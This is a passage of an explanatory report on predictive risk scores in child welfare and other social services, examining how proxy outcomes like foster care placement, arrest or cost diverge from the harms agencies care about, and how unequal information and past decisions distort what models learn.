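# Proxy outcomes and unequal information in AI-assisted social service decisions

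## Risk scores and the decisions they inform in social services

Some public agencies give staff predictive risk scores to help them decide, for example, which reports of child abuse to investigate or which families to offer housing help. A statistical model produces the scores. Its developers choose an event recorded in past cases and use those records to fit a formula that ranks new cases by how likely the event is. Staff then weigh the score against everything else they know.

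Researchers have studied the use of these scores most closely in child welfare. Child protection agencies in the United States respond to about four million calls alleging maltreatment a year, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a study of one such score in Colorado. The agencies cannot visit every family, so hotline staff send some reports for investigation ("screen in") and close the rest without one ("screen out"). Wrongly screening out a report can leave a child in danger, and wrongly screening one in puts a family through a needless, intrusive investigation.

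Agencies have no complete record of serious harm to children, so developers train risk models to predict something agencies do record, such as placement in foster care. These models use database records, but much of the important information about a new report comes by telephone.

### From the phone call to the decision

In a hypothetical case, a teacher calls the hotline about a seven-year-old girl who has come to school hungry three days in a row and has a bruise she will not explain. The teacher mentions that the girl's grandmother, who used to pick her up, has stopped coming, and that a man the teacher does not know now waits at the gate.

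In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, three-quarters of reports come from people, such as teachers, whom the law requires to report suspected abuse or neglect. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and most reports then go to a team of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, that meets the next weekday morning. The team hears the full account of the call read aloud. One member searches the databases, one source at a time, while another types notes into a shared document about earlier reports on the family, past investigations, and contact with the criminal justice system. Where the scoring tool is available, someone, usually the supervisor, opens it after the account of the call and reads out a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The tool displays the highest score in the household most prominently. The team then talks until everyone agrees on a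 response.

About 30 percent of reports in that county lead to an investigation, compared with a national average of roughly 50 percent. If the team screens the girl's case in, an investigator visits the home, decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, and in extreme situations recommends foster care. If the team screens it out, the family may get a voluntary visit or no contact, and often never learns that anyone called.

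Colorado's model draws on several hundred variables covering demographic facts (excluding race, ethnicity and disability), limited records from social services, and the household's earlier dealings with child protection, which supply most of its predictive power. About 71 percent of the children in the study had some such family history, and the model had much less information about the other 29 percent.

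That model uses nothing from the teacher's call. The text of new reports does not reach the state servers that compute the score, and the developers did not use the category of the current allegation either. Only the people in the room know about the bruise, the missing grandmother and the man at the gate. The workers could look up nearly everything the model uses, so the information overlap, the share of the model's information that the person already has, was in principle almost complete. But a team with a few minutes per family will not absorb several hundred variables, so they may still learn something new from a summary of records that any of them could open.

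Other agencies divide the information differently. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a screening score since 2016. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the county's data warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, from 29 social service areas. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the county's model, which drew on jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records as well as child welfare files. Unlike the first version, it also used the type of allegation. Two children with the same family history could therefore get different scores if one was reported as hungry and the other as bruised, which could not happen in Colorado.

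In both places, people decide whether to investigate, within limits set by law. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), summarizing an outside evaluation, explains that Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report in its more urgent category. The score therefore bears only on the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect or a risk of harm. Colorado law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and would probably score low. A child with a long history may well score 20, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect under state law.

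The two agencies put different amounts of pressure on staff to follow the tool. Colorado's teams could ignore it without professional consequences. In Allegheny County, the software preselects an answer for some high and low scores, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 is in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of the number, and the software preselects screen-in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is aged seven or over, it preselects screen-out. Supervisors can override either default. Neither agency gives the score to the investigator who visits the home. An investigator who knew about a score of 20 might be more likely to seek a removal, which would affect both the family and the records, because the prediction would then help to cause the event it predicted.

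### The notation

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a common notation for such cases in a causal diagram of how information, decisions and outcomes affect one another. The diagram's five symbols apply to the teacher's report as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Observables: information the model receives | The household's earlier reports and investigations, the children's ages |
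| Z | Unobservables: relevant information the model does not receive but a person may have | The bruise, the grandmother's absence, the man at the gate |
| D | The decision | Screen in or screen out |
| Y* | Target outcome: what the decision-maker cares about | Whether the girl suffers serious harm |
| Y | Proxy outcome: the recorded event the model predicts | Whether she enters foster care within two years |

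In the diagram, arrows run from X to both the human judgement and the model's prediction, while the arrow from Z reaches only the human judgement. Arrows also run from the decision D to both outcomes, because an investigation can protect a child but can also lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened. A measurement process, which may be good or bad, connects Y* to Y. Which information belongs to X and which to Z depends on each agency's data systems and design choices, as the treatment of allegations in Colorado and Pennsylvania shows, and developers can change this division.

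With these symbols the two difficulties come apart. The score is an estimate of

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X),$$

the probability that a child with these records enters foster care. The team would like to know something closer to

$$P(Y^* = 1 \mid X, Z),$$

the probability that this child, given the records and the call, comes to serious harm. Replacing Y* with Y creates target-construct mismatch, a systematic difference between what the model predicts and the goal the decision serves. Dropping Z creates unequal information between the person and the model.

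Proxy outcomes and unequal information need separate fixes. Suppose a county's model uses family history to predict foster care placement. If the county retrained it on a perfect record of which children had come to harm, the model would predict the right outcome, but it would still give the same score to two girls with the same family history, one reported for a bruise and the other for a missed dental appointment. If engineers instead fed every word of every call into the existing model, it would become better at predicting foster care. If judges in that county tended to remove children for reasons only loosely connected to danger, the model would get better at predicting those removals too.

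Caseworkers complain mostly about unequal information. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of their discussions. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and passed over those in the middle. When their decision departed from the score, they said that the model put too much weight on history and lacked context. In the notation, they were appealing to Z. The transcripts are good evidence of how workers justify disagreement, but they don't show whether the context workers cited made their decisions more accurate, since anyone who has already decided to set a score aside can find a reason in the details of a call.

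### How past records become a score

The models in Pennsylvania and Colorado are supervised, meaning that developers fit them to past cases whose outcomes are already on file. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the 2019 Allegheny version in enough detail to follow the procedure.

The model's developers began with 82,211 observations from April 2010 to July 2014, each a child named on a particular report. They kept the 45,801 in which the county had sent an investigator. They attached 451 variables (the X) to each observation, along with a yes-or-no record of whether the child entered out-of-home care within two years (the Y). They fitted the model to 70 percent of these cases and set aside the rest for testing.

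The fitting method they chose is a form of regression called LASSO. In its logistic version, which Colorado used, the predicted probability is

$$p(X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_k x_k)}},$$

where each $x$ is one recorded fact and each $b$ is its weight. A computer searches for the weights that give high probabilities to children who did enter care and low probabilities to those who did not. LASSO adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, and the penalty drives many of them to exactly zero. In Allegheny County 126 of the 451 variables survived. No one tells the procedure what abuse is. It has the column of yeses and noes, and it keeps whatever helps to reproduce that column.

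The developers turn probabilities into scores by sorting all the children by predicted probability and dividing the list into twenty equal groups. A score of 20 means that the child is in the top 5 percent. The score is thus a rank, and the predicted risk rises very unevenly from one score to the next. In Colorado, the predicted probability of removal within two years was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15, and 48 percent at 20. Even at 20, the model predicted that slightly more than half of the children would not enter care in that period. The tool displayed these percentages in a corner of the screen, but the teams appear to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

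Using the highest score in the household also changes what the score means. The scale is set so that 15 percent of children score 18 or above, but 24 percent of reports in Allegheny County met the 2019 definition of high risk, which required a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger. One would expect roughly this difference, since a report with three children has three chances to reach the threshold.

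### What AUC measures

Developers usually summarise a model's performance with the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Pick at random one child who later entered foster care and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the child who entered care had the higher score:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(X_i) > s(X_j) \mid Y_i = 1,\ Y_j = 0\big),$$

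with ties counted as half. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both the 2019 Allegheny model and the Colorado model reached 0.76, so each put about three pairs in four in the right order.

An AUC is only as reliable as the test used to calculate it. The first Allegheny model's developers reported an AUC between 0.77 and 0.78, but later acknowledged that this was too high. They had kept each child in either the training data or the test data, but siblings could be split between the two, so the test cases were not really new. For the second version, they kept all the children on a report in the same set.

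Even an accurate AUC measures only how well a model ranks children across all possible pairs of one child who enters care and one who does not, and many of those pairs are easy to rank. It does not show how many children above a given threshold will enter care. An overall AUC can also hide differences between groups. The 2019 model's AUC was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others.

The deeper limit is that the formula uses Y but not Y*, and the two can differ widely. Suppose that 20 of 100 children come from families with long files and get a high score, while the other 80 get a low one. The county removes ten children (Y), eight of them from the long-file group. The score's AUC for removal is 0.83, which would please most developers. Suppose that ten children also suffer serious harm (Y*), but at the same rate in both groups, so that two have long files and eight have short ones. The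 score's AUC for harm is 0.50, so it ranks children by danger no better than chance, and no amount of testing against removal records could reveal this.

Real counties are presumably far better than this, since courts do not order removals at random and severe abuse is one reason they order them. But this claim about how Y relates to Y* needs evidence from outside the model's own test set. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that true maltreatment rates are very hard, perhaps impossible, to determine, and that a model such as theirs may be predicting the child protection system's response instead of the underlying danger. For this reason they compared the scores with hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did in Colorado.

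### Where agencies use scores in 2026

Most American child welfare agencies still assess risk with manual tools, according to the federal Administration for Children and Families in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). With these tools, a worker fills in a questionnaire whose questions and weights are fixed. By Allegheny County's count, about two-thirds of states used some form of the most common tool, Structured Decision Making, in 2024. *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (2026), by the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, describes an intake process built around that tool.

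Predictive scores have spread mainly county by county. Allegheny County's 2024 review lists Los Angeles County in California and Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado among the users of such decision aids. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) noted that several early attempts to use them had already ended.

The federal government now wants whole states to use the models. In May 2026 it offered $6 million for pilots (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). Ten jurisdictions won grants, including Indiana, which will receive roughly $600,000 (Indiana Department of Child Services, *DCS to receive grant from ACF*, 2026). The grants don't reliably indicate how many hotlines will use a score, because they can fund other kinds of models. Indiana, for example, is building one to match foster children with families (Focal News, *Indiana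 DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm*, 2026).

New York City also uses risk scores away from the hotline. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026) lists six predictive tools run by the city's Administration for Children's Services. The oldest, dating from 2018, scores every open investigation on its tenth day. The agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit has time to review about 3,000, so it reviews those with the highest scores. The reviewers look for gaps in the investigators' work, and neither they nor the investigators learn the score. Here D is the choice of which investigations to review, and the proxy Y is a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months, meaning one that an investigator has found the evidence to support. This proxy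 is closer to harm than foster care is, but it still depends on someone making a report and an investigator confirming it.

The other five tools forecast caseloads, select families for closer attention at planning conferences, help direct 100 housing vouchers, group service providers by the risk of the families they serve, and identify low-risk families who have been in services for a long time. For each tool, the city publishes the predicted outcome, the years its training data cover and, except for the caseload forecast, the size of the training set. It describes the inputs only in general terms. Critics say the city discloses far too little. *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (Defector, 2026) drew on an earlier investigation by The Markup, a news site, which found that the original severe-harm model used 279 variables, including the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood.

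## How the recorded outcome differs from the decision-maker's goal

A social worker deciding about the girl with the bruise is thinking about harm. Harm is a construct, a concept that people reason with but cannot observe directly. Medical need, job performance and creditworthiness are constructs too. To predict a construct, a developer has to pick something countable to stand for it. Guerdan and colleagues point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that this choice amounts to a theory of how the construct shows up in data, even if nobody has written it down.

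Construct validity is how well a measure captures the intended concept. It differs from reliability, which is how consistent the measure's results are. Suppose one judge hears every removal case in a county and for twenty years follows the rule of removing children from homes without heating. The county's foster care records would be very reliable, and a model could predict them well, but they would have low construct validity as a measure of serious harm.

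Some target-construct mismatch comes from outcome measurement error, where the record misses real cases or includes false ones. For example, it may miss a child whose injuries nobody reports, or wrongly include a child whom a court removes from a poor but safe home. Mismatch also arises when decision-makers have goals that even a perfect record of harm would not cover.

### What recording errors do to a risk estimate

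Let $a$ be the rate of false records, the probability that a child who does not come to serious harm enters foster care anyway. Let $b$ be the rate of missed cases, the probability that a child who does come to serious harm never enters it:

$$a = P(Y=1 \mid Y^*=0), \qquad b = P(Y=0 \mid Y^*=1).$$

Now take all the children with the same records $x$. Some of those who enter care have come to harm, and they make up a share $(1-b)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid x)$ of all these children. The others who enter care have not, and their share is $a\,[1-P(Y^*=1 \mid x)]$. Adding the two gives

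$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = a + (1-a-b)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid x).$$

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses this equation with a separate pair of error rates for each possible decision, because an investigation can change what the agency later records.

The equation describes a straight line with intercept $a$ and slope $1-a-b$. If the same two rates apply to every family and $a+b$ is below 1, the slope is positive, so a family with a higher true risk always has a higher recorded risk, even when the errors are large. If $a+b$ equals 1, the line is flat and the record contains no information about harm. If $a+b$ is above 1, the slope is negative and the ranking is reversed.

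This error distorts the probabilities themselves. With $a$ at 2 percent and $b$ at 50 percent, a child who is certain to come to harm has a recorded risk of only 50 percent, and every other child's is lower. An agency that acted only when the predicted probability exceeded 50 percent would never act. An agency that used ranks, such as the 1-to-20 scores in Pennsylvania and Colorado, would not be affected by this particular error.

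All of this depends on the error rates being the same for everyone. Consider two families whose rates differ:

| | True risk | False records (a) | Missed cases (b) | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 40% | 2% | 50% | 2% + 48% × 40% = 21.2% |
| Family B | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% + 70% × 30% = 31% |

Family A is the more dangerous home, but a model that fitted the records perfectly would rank Family B higher. More data of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong order. Family A's true risk would have to exceed 60 percent before its recorded risk overtook Family B's. The order is reversed only because the two families' error rates differ. If both had Family A's error rates, their recorded risks would be in the right order, at 21.2 percent for Family A and 16.4 percent for Family B. The order would also be right if both had Family B's error rates, at 38 and 31 percent.

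In principle a developer can run the equation backwards:

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid x) = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x) - a}{1-a-b}.$$

It is hard to estimate $a$ and $b$ without observing $Y^*$. One approach uses the lowest and highest recorded risks. The lowest equals $a$ if some people in the data have a true risk of zero, and the highest equals $1-b$ if some are certain to have the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues tried this on data from Oregon's 2008 health insurance lottery, after deliberately adding errors to the outcome records. Their correction performed about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes when they supplied the real error rates. It performed poorly when they estimated $b$ from the highest recorded risk, because the highest true risk in the data was about 85 percent rather than 100 percent. They could detect this problem only because they had kept the original outcomes, which a child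 protection agency does not have.

### Why closely observed families can look riskier

The two invented families could easily live in the same county. Suppose Family B receives public benefits, attends a county clinic and lives in supervised housing. Several professionals see its children every month, and most of these professionals are legally required to report suspected abuse. Family A has a private doctor, teaches its children at home and rarely has visitors.

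If a child in Family A comes to harm, there is a 50 percent chance ($b$) that the agency never acts. People are much more likely to notice harm in Family B, so $b$ is 20 percent there. But the same attention produces reports about an empty fridge on the day before payday, or a bruise from football. A few of these reports lead to a placement that the child did not need, so $a$ is 10 percent for Family B, compared with 2 percent for Family A. Closer observation therefore raises recorded risk both by lowering $b$ and by raising $a$.

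Measuring this effect requires an independent record of what people actually did. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of traffic enforcement that estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones. The study found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often.

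How closely people are observed also affects a model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two hypothetical people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. The same number of offences leads to more arrests where there are more police. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person who lives there has therefore probably offended less and is less likely to offend in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise that person's score, even though they pose the lower risk.

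Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for a model linear in a given feature, developers should leave that feature out if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. This contradicts the usual advice to give a model all available data. LASSO, the fitting method used in Allegheny County, does not solve the problem, because it discards features that fail to predict the proxy and keeps those that predict it, even if they are correlated with the true outcome in the opposite direction.

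Developers can calculate the correlation with the proxy from their own data, but they usually have to assume the correlation with the true outcome. To test how much this assumption matters, the same researchers took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county and simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. The model without neighbourhood data predicted the simulated offences better whenever they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest history, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend. The model with neighbourhood data predicted better when they assumed that those people were more likely to offend by a large enough margin. The simulation cannot show which assumption is true of that county.

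Child welfare models are vulnerable to the same problem because they draw so much of their predictive power from families' past contact with the agency. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, notes that critics have asked whether screening models simply flag families who have more dealings with social services. A long file can reflect danger in the home or frequent visits by officials. It usually reflects some of both, and a model that predicts only foster care cannot separate the two.

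### Health costs and health need

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complicated illnesses for programmes that provide extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product that predicted each patient's future health care costs. The health system wanted to find the sickest patients, so $Y^*$ was health need and $Y$ was cost.

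The sample covered 100,009 patient-years, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The software used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs. It automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was at or above the 97th percentile. It prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who were below that threshold but at or above the 55th percentile.

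The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients the software classed as very high risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, largely because Black patients had poorer access to care. In the equation, $b$ was higher for Black patients because more of their illness was not reflected in costs.

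According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of extra-help recipients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Testing the software's predictions against the proxy, cost, would not have revealed the problem, because they were equally accurate for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional check of construct validity. That is true if the construct is use of health care. But Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the error with a fairly conventional check, comparing scores with illness, which worked because they had named need as the construct. If poor access to care also leaves illnesses undiagnosed, however,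 their measure of illness, a count of diagnoses, understates Black patients' need, and the true gap is wider than the published one.

In 2023, Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed a synthetic version of the data from the 2019 study, which the original team had released. They set thresholds at the 55th percentile of cost and of chronic illness, then counted how often patients were above one threshold but below the other. A patient above only the cost threshold was a false positive, and one above only the illness threshold was a false negative.

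| Patients | Number | False records (a) | Missed cases (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled in the programme | 48,332 | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled in the programme | 452 | 64% | 13% |

These rates differ enough that ranking patients by their chance of high costs can place less ill patients above sicker ones. Enrolled patients below the illness line had a 64 percent chance of high costs, compared with 61 percent for patients above the line who were outside the programme. Guerdan and colleagues consider the difference consistent with closer medical supervision, which leads to more tests and treatment. But the health system did not enrol patients at random, so unmeasured differences between the patients could account for some of it.

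In 2024, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the same data to study what a health system could do if cost were the only outcome it could train on. They built one model that predicted future cost from all 150 available predictors and another that used only the 128 describing current health, leaving out past spending and demographic facts. Removing these inputs partly made up for cost's flaws as a training outcome. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients.

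### Arrest and offending

Courts use risk tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train the tools to predict new arrests. Researchers have long known that arrest is a doubtful measure of drug and traffic offences, because police find many of these by looking for them, and they look harder in some places. Arrest for a violent crime seemed more reliable, because officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest, and the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys.

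Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this belief in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often police arrested the offender.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
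|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Geography explains much of the lower arrest rate for Black offenders. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 percent of those with white offenders, so the city's low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

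For a risk tool, the difference between cities matters as much as the difference between races. If one person in Memphis and one in Nashville each have a 30 percent chance of committing an assault that comes to police attention, their recorded risks at those cities' arrest rates are 7.8 percent and 16.2 percent, ignoring wrongful arrests. A tool trained on both cities would therefore associate anything more common among Memphis defendants with lower risk. The type of offence distorts recorded risk in the same way. Police made arrests in only about a quarter of the rapes they knew of, so a tool trained on arrests will tend to understate the danger from sex offenders.

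Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrest rates are lower where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, or to rule out differences in how agencies keep records. An agency that failed to submit incidents without an arrest would have a misleadingly high arrest rate. The data also exclude crimes that never reached the police, which made up about three in five violent victimisations in 2019, so the true rate of missed cases is much higher than the table implies.

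No single correction applies to all incidents. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each incident, the association between race and arrest changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they examined. In an earlier paper, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) varied their assumptions about recording errors in two criminal justice data sets. Even small biases in the records could call into question a conclusion about whether a tool treated racial groups fairly, so an audit that treats arrest as the true outcome is subject to the same kind of bias it is supposed to detect.

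### Benefit fraud and homelessness

The UK Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which a database does not contain, so the department used a record of whether the claim included an inaccuracy. Coston describes this choice and notes that it counted honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. Independent investigations reported by journalists in 2024 found that the system made systematically more errors for some groups, with differences by age, disability and other characteristics.

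Records of inaccurate claims include honest mistakes as well as fraud, and honest mistakes may be more common in some groups than in others. Suppose that 4 percent of claimants in one group commit fraud, and that 20 percent of the honest claimants make a mistake because their circumstances are complicated and the forms are long. In another group, 6 percent commit fraud and 5 percent of the honest claimants make a mistake. If the department catches every inaccuracy, the recorded rates are 23.2 and 10.7 percent, so the group with less fraud has more than twice the recorded rate of the other. These figures are invented, and the investigations' findings could have other causes, but the calculation shows how a model could single out people who find the forms difficult.

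With homelessness, the more likely error is a missed case. Agencies that want to direct housing help before people lose their homes need an outcome to predict. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a system for offering rental assistance that Allegheny County's human services department worked on with researchers. Shelters keep records, so shelter stays are an obvious outcome to use, but those records omit people who sleep in cars or on a relative's sofa. In a district with no shelter nearby, $b$ could be close to 100 percent, and a model trained on shelter stays would associate living there with a lower risk of homelessness. Its predictions would then direct help to places that already have services. Estimating the size of this error in a particular city would require street counts or surveys of people who never reach a shelter.

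### Goals that the predicted outcome leaves out

Even if an agency solved all these problems and predicted serious harm perfectly, its staff would still have other goals to consider. These omitted payoffs are goals that matter to the decision-maker but are not part of the predicted outcome.

One of them is sparing families a needless investigation. Let $B$ be the value of investigating when a child is in danger, and $C$ the cost of investigating when the child is safe. If nothing else matters, investigation is worthwhile when

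$$P(Y^*=1 \mid X,Z) > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

A team should investigate above a risk of 10 percent if it considers $B$ nine times as large as $C$, and above 25 percent if it considers $B$ three times as large. Two teams could therefore agree that a child's risk is 15 percent and reasonably reach opposite decisions. A better prediction would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much an intrusion into family life matters.

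The law sometimes leaves decision-makers no choice, as it does for Colorado's teams when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. An agency may also decide, for fairness, to leave race or disability out of a family's score, as Colorado did, even if including it would raise the AUC. Judges setting bail similarly have to weigh the risk of a new crime against the defendant's liberty, and a tool that predicts only new crime doesn't account for liberty.

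Risk models in child welfare may also target long-term outcomes while social workers are weighing immediate threats to a child's safety, as Guerdan, Coston and colleagues note. If one caller reports a toddler alone in a flat tonight and another describes months of worsening neglect, a perfect model might give both children the same 30 percent risk of serious harm within two years, but only the toddler needs a visit within the hour. Children with a low two-year risk can also need urgent help, for instance when a reliable parent is suddenly taken to hospital and nobody else is at home.

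Omitted payoffs make human decisions hard to evaluate. A worker who investigates the low-scoring toddler will look mistaken in any evaluation that counts only later foster care placements. Research on bail has the same problem, because a judge who departs from a risk score may be making an error or pursuing a goal that the score leaves out. Most laboratory experiments avoid the issue. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of people making decisions with predictive models. In 66 of them, researchers treated the proxy as the target, gave participants no information that the model lacked, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. Only two studies examined omitted payoffs. If the others find that people do worse when they ignore a model, that result may not apply to a hotline.

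### When a flawed proxy may still improve on unaided judgement

Defenders of risk scores can accept all of this and reply that unaided human judgement is worse. Staff do not observe $Y^*$ either. They get tired, differ from one another, and may judge the same report differently on different days, whereas a model gives the same score to the same records every time. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge a long line of research in which simple statistical formulas outperformed expert judgement at many prediction tasks.

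Families A and B help show when this reply succeeds. Suppose that a screener's estimates are right on average but vary around each family's true risk with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The screener will rank the two families, whose true risks are 40 and 30 percent, in the wrong order about 32 percent of the time. A model trained on foster care will rank them in the wrong order every time. But it will correctly order any two families whom agencies observe equally closely, since their error rates are the same. If every comparison in a county involved a ten-point difference in true risk, the model would make fewer mistakes overall than the screener if fewer than about a third of comparisons were like the one between A and B.

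A proxy can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, as long as its errors are spread fairly evenly across families. When the errors correlate with poverty or neighbourhood, the score's consistency hurts the affected families, because the same error recurs whenever anyone consults the score, whereas a second human screener might judge a family more fairly than the first did.

Research comparing formulas with experts doesn't settle which makes better decisions in child welfare. Grading both against a recorded outcome favors a formula fitted to that outcome. If the formula was designed to predict placements while the expert was trying to prevent harm, the formula's higher score shows mainly that it was better at predicting placements.

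An advantage of a written formula is that outsiders can examine it. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the error in the health care software to a particular choice of outcome and calculate what a different rule would do. Nobody can do the same with the unwritten standards of several hundred doctors, who may also have been giving too little help to Black patients. Unaided judgement can also suffer from the observation problem, since social workers read the same files and may take a long one as a sign of danger. They have an advantage over the model when they know how the file grew, for instance that a hostile neighbour made four of the five earlier reports.

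## How past decisions change what the model learns

A long file can mislead because officials helped to fill it. Officials' past decisions also affect the outcomes that developers train the model to predict. This is called decision dependency, and it causes problems even when the records are accurate. When a county investigates a report, it may arrange counselling or home visits, and a child who would otherwise have come to harm may be safe six months later. That child's record then looks like that of a child who was never in danger.

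Suppose a county wants to prevent second reports of maltreatment within six months, and it records every such report. It serves two groups of families, and its database includes which group each family is in.

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Share helped | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% | 80% | 20% × 40% + 80% × 10% = 16% |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | Any | 20% |

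A model that fitted these records perfectly would rank Group A as safer than Group B, even though Group A's families face twice the risk if the county leaves them alone and are the only ones who benefit from help. If staff trusted the score and stopped helping Group A, its rate of second reports would rise from 16 to 40 percent. The distortion grows as the county helps more of Group A, and the model ranks Group A as safer once the county helps more than two-thirds of its families.

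Let $D=1$ if the agency acts and $D=0$ if it does not. Each family has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ if the agency acts and $Y(0)$ if it does not, but only one of them happens. A model fitted to all the records estimates $E[Y \mid X]$, the risk under past practice. (For a yes-or-no outcome, the expected value $E$ is the probability.) A hotline team deciding whether to act needs $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, the risk without intervention.

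Risk estimates based on past practice also go out of date when practice changes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bail reforms and pretrial services that make rearrest less likely. A model trained on records from before these changes will overestimate the risk of rearrest.

### Missing outcomes and unrepresentative cases

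The county in the example records second reports whether or not it helped the family. Agencies can observe other outcomes only if they make a particular decision, a problem known as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the paper that coined the term, uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. In child welfare, an agency normally learns whether a report will lead to foster care only if it investigates.

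The developers of Allegheny County's 2019 model dealt with this by leaving out reports the county had not investigated. Their score therefore estimates the chance of foster care after an investigation. A family that needs only a visit and some practical help to keep a child safe could get a low score, even if the child would be in danger without the visit.

Selection bias arises when the information that guided past decisions makes some kinds of case more common than others among the recorded outcomes. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, note that hotline workers are more likely to screen in a report if the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse, so the screened-out reports contain more families with short files. A model's accuracy on those families is a poor guide to its accuracy on families with long files. If staff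 relied only on facts in the database, developers can correct for the imbalance because they can see how the two sets of families differ.

They cannot do this when there is confounding, meaning that something outside the model's data influenced both the decision and the outcome. In the teacher's report about the girl with the bruise, the unknown man at the gate makes the team more likely to investigate and may also make harm more likely. Children in two families with identical records can then face different risks, and the team will more often have investigated the family where the risk was higher. Guerdan and colleagues point out that information the model lacks can help a person working with it when decisions do not affect outcomes. When they do, the same information can distort the model's training data.

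### Decisions that help and decisions that grant an opportunity

The potential outcome a developer should predict depends on what the decision does. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish decisions that deliver help from decisions that grant an opportunity. Investigating a report and tutoring a student are meant to reduce a risk, so staff need to know what the risk would be if they did nothing, $E[Y(0) \mid X]$. According to *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, public employment agencies also want to know whether a jobseeker would find work without further support.

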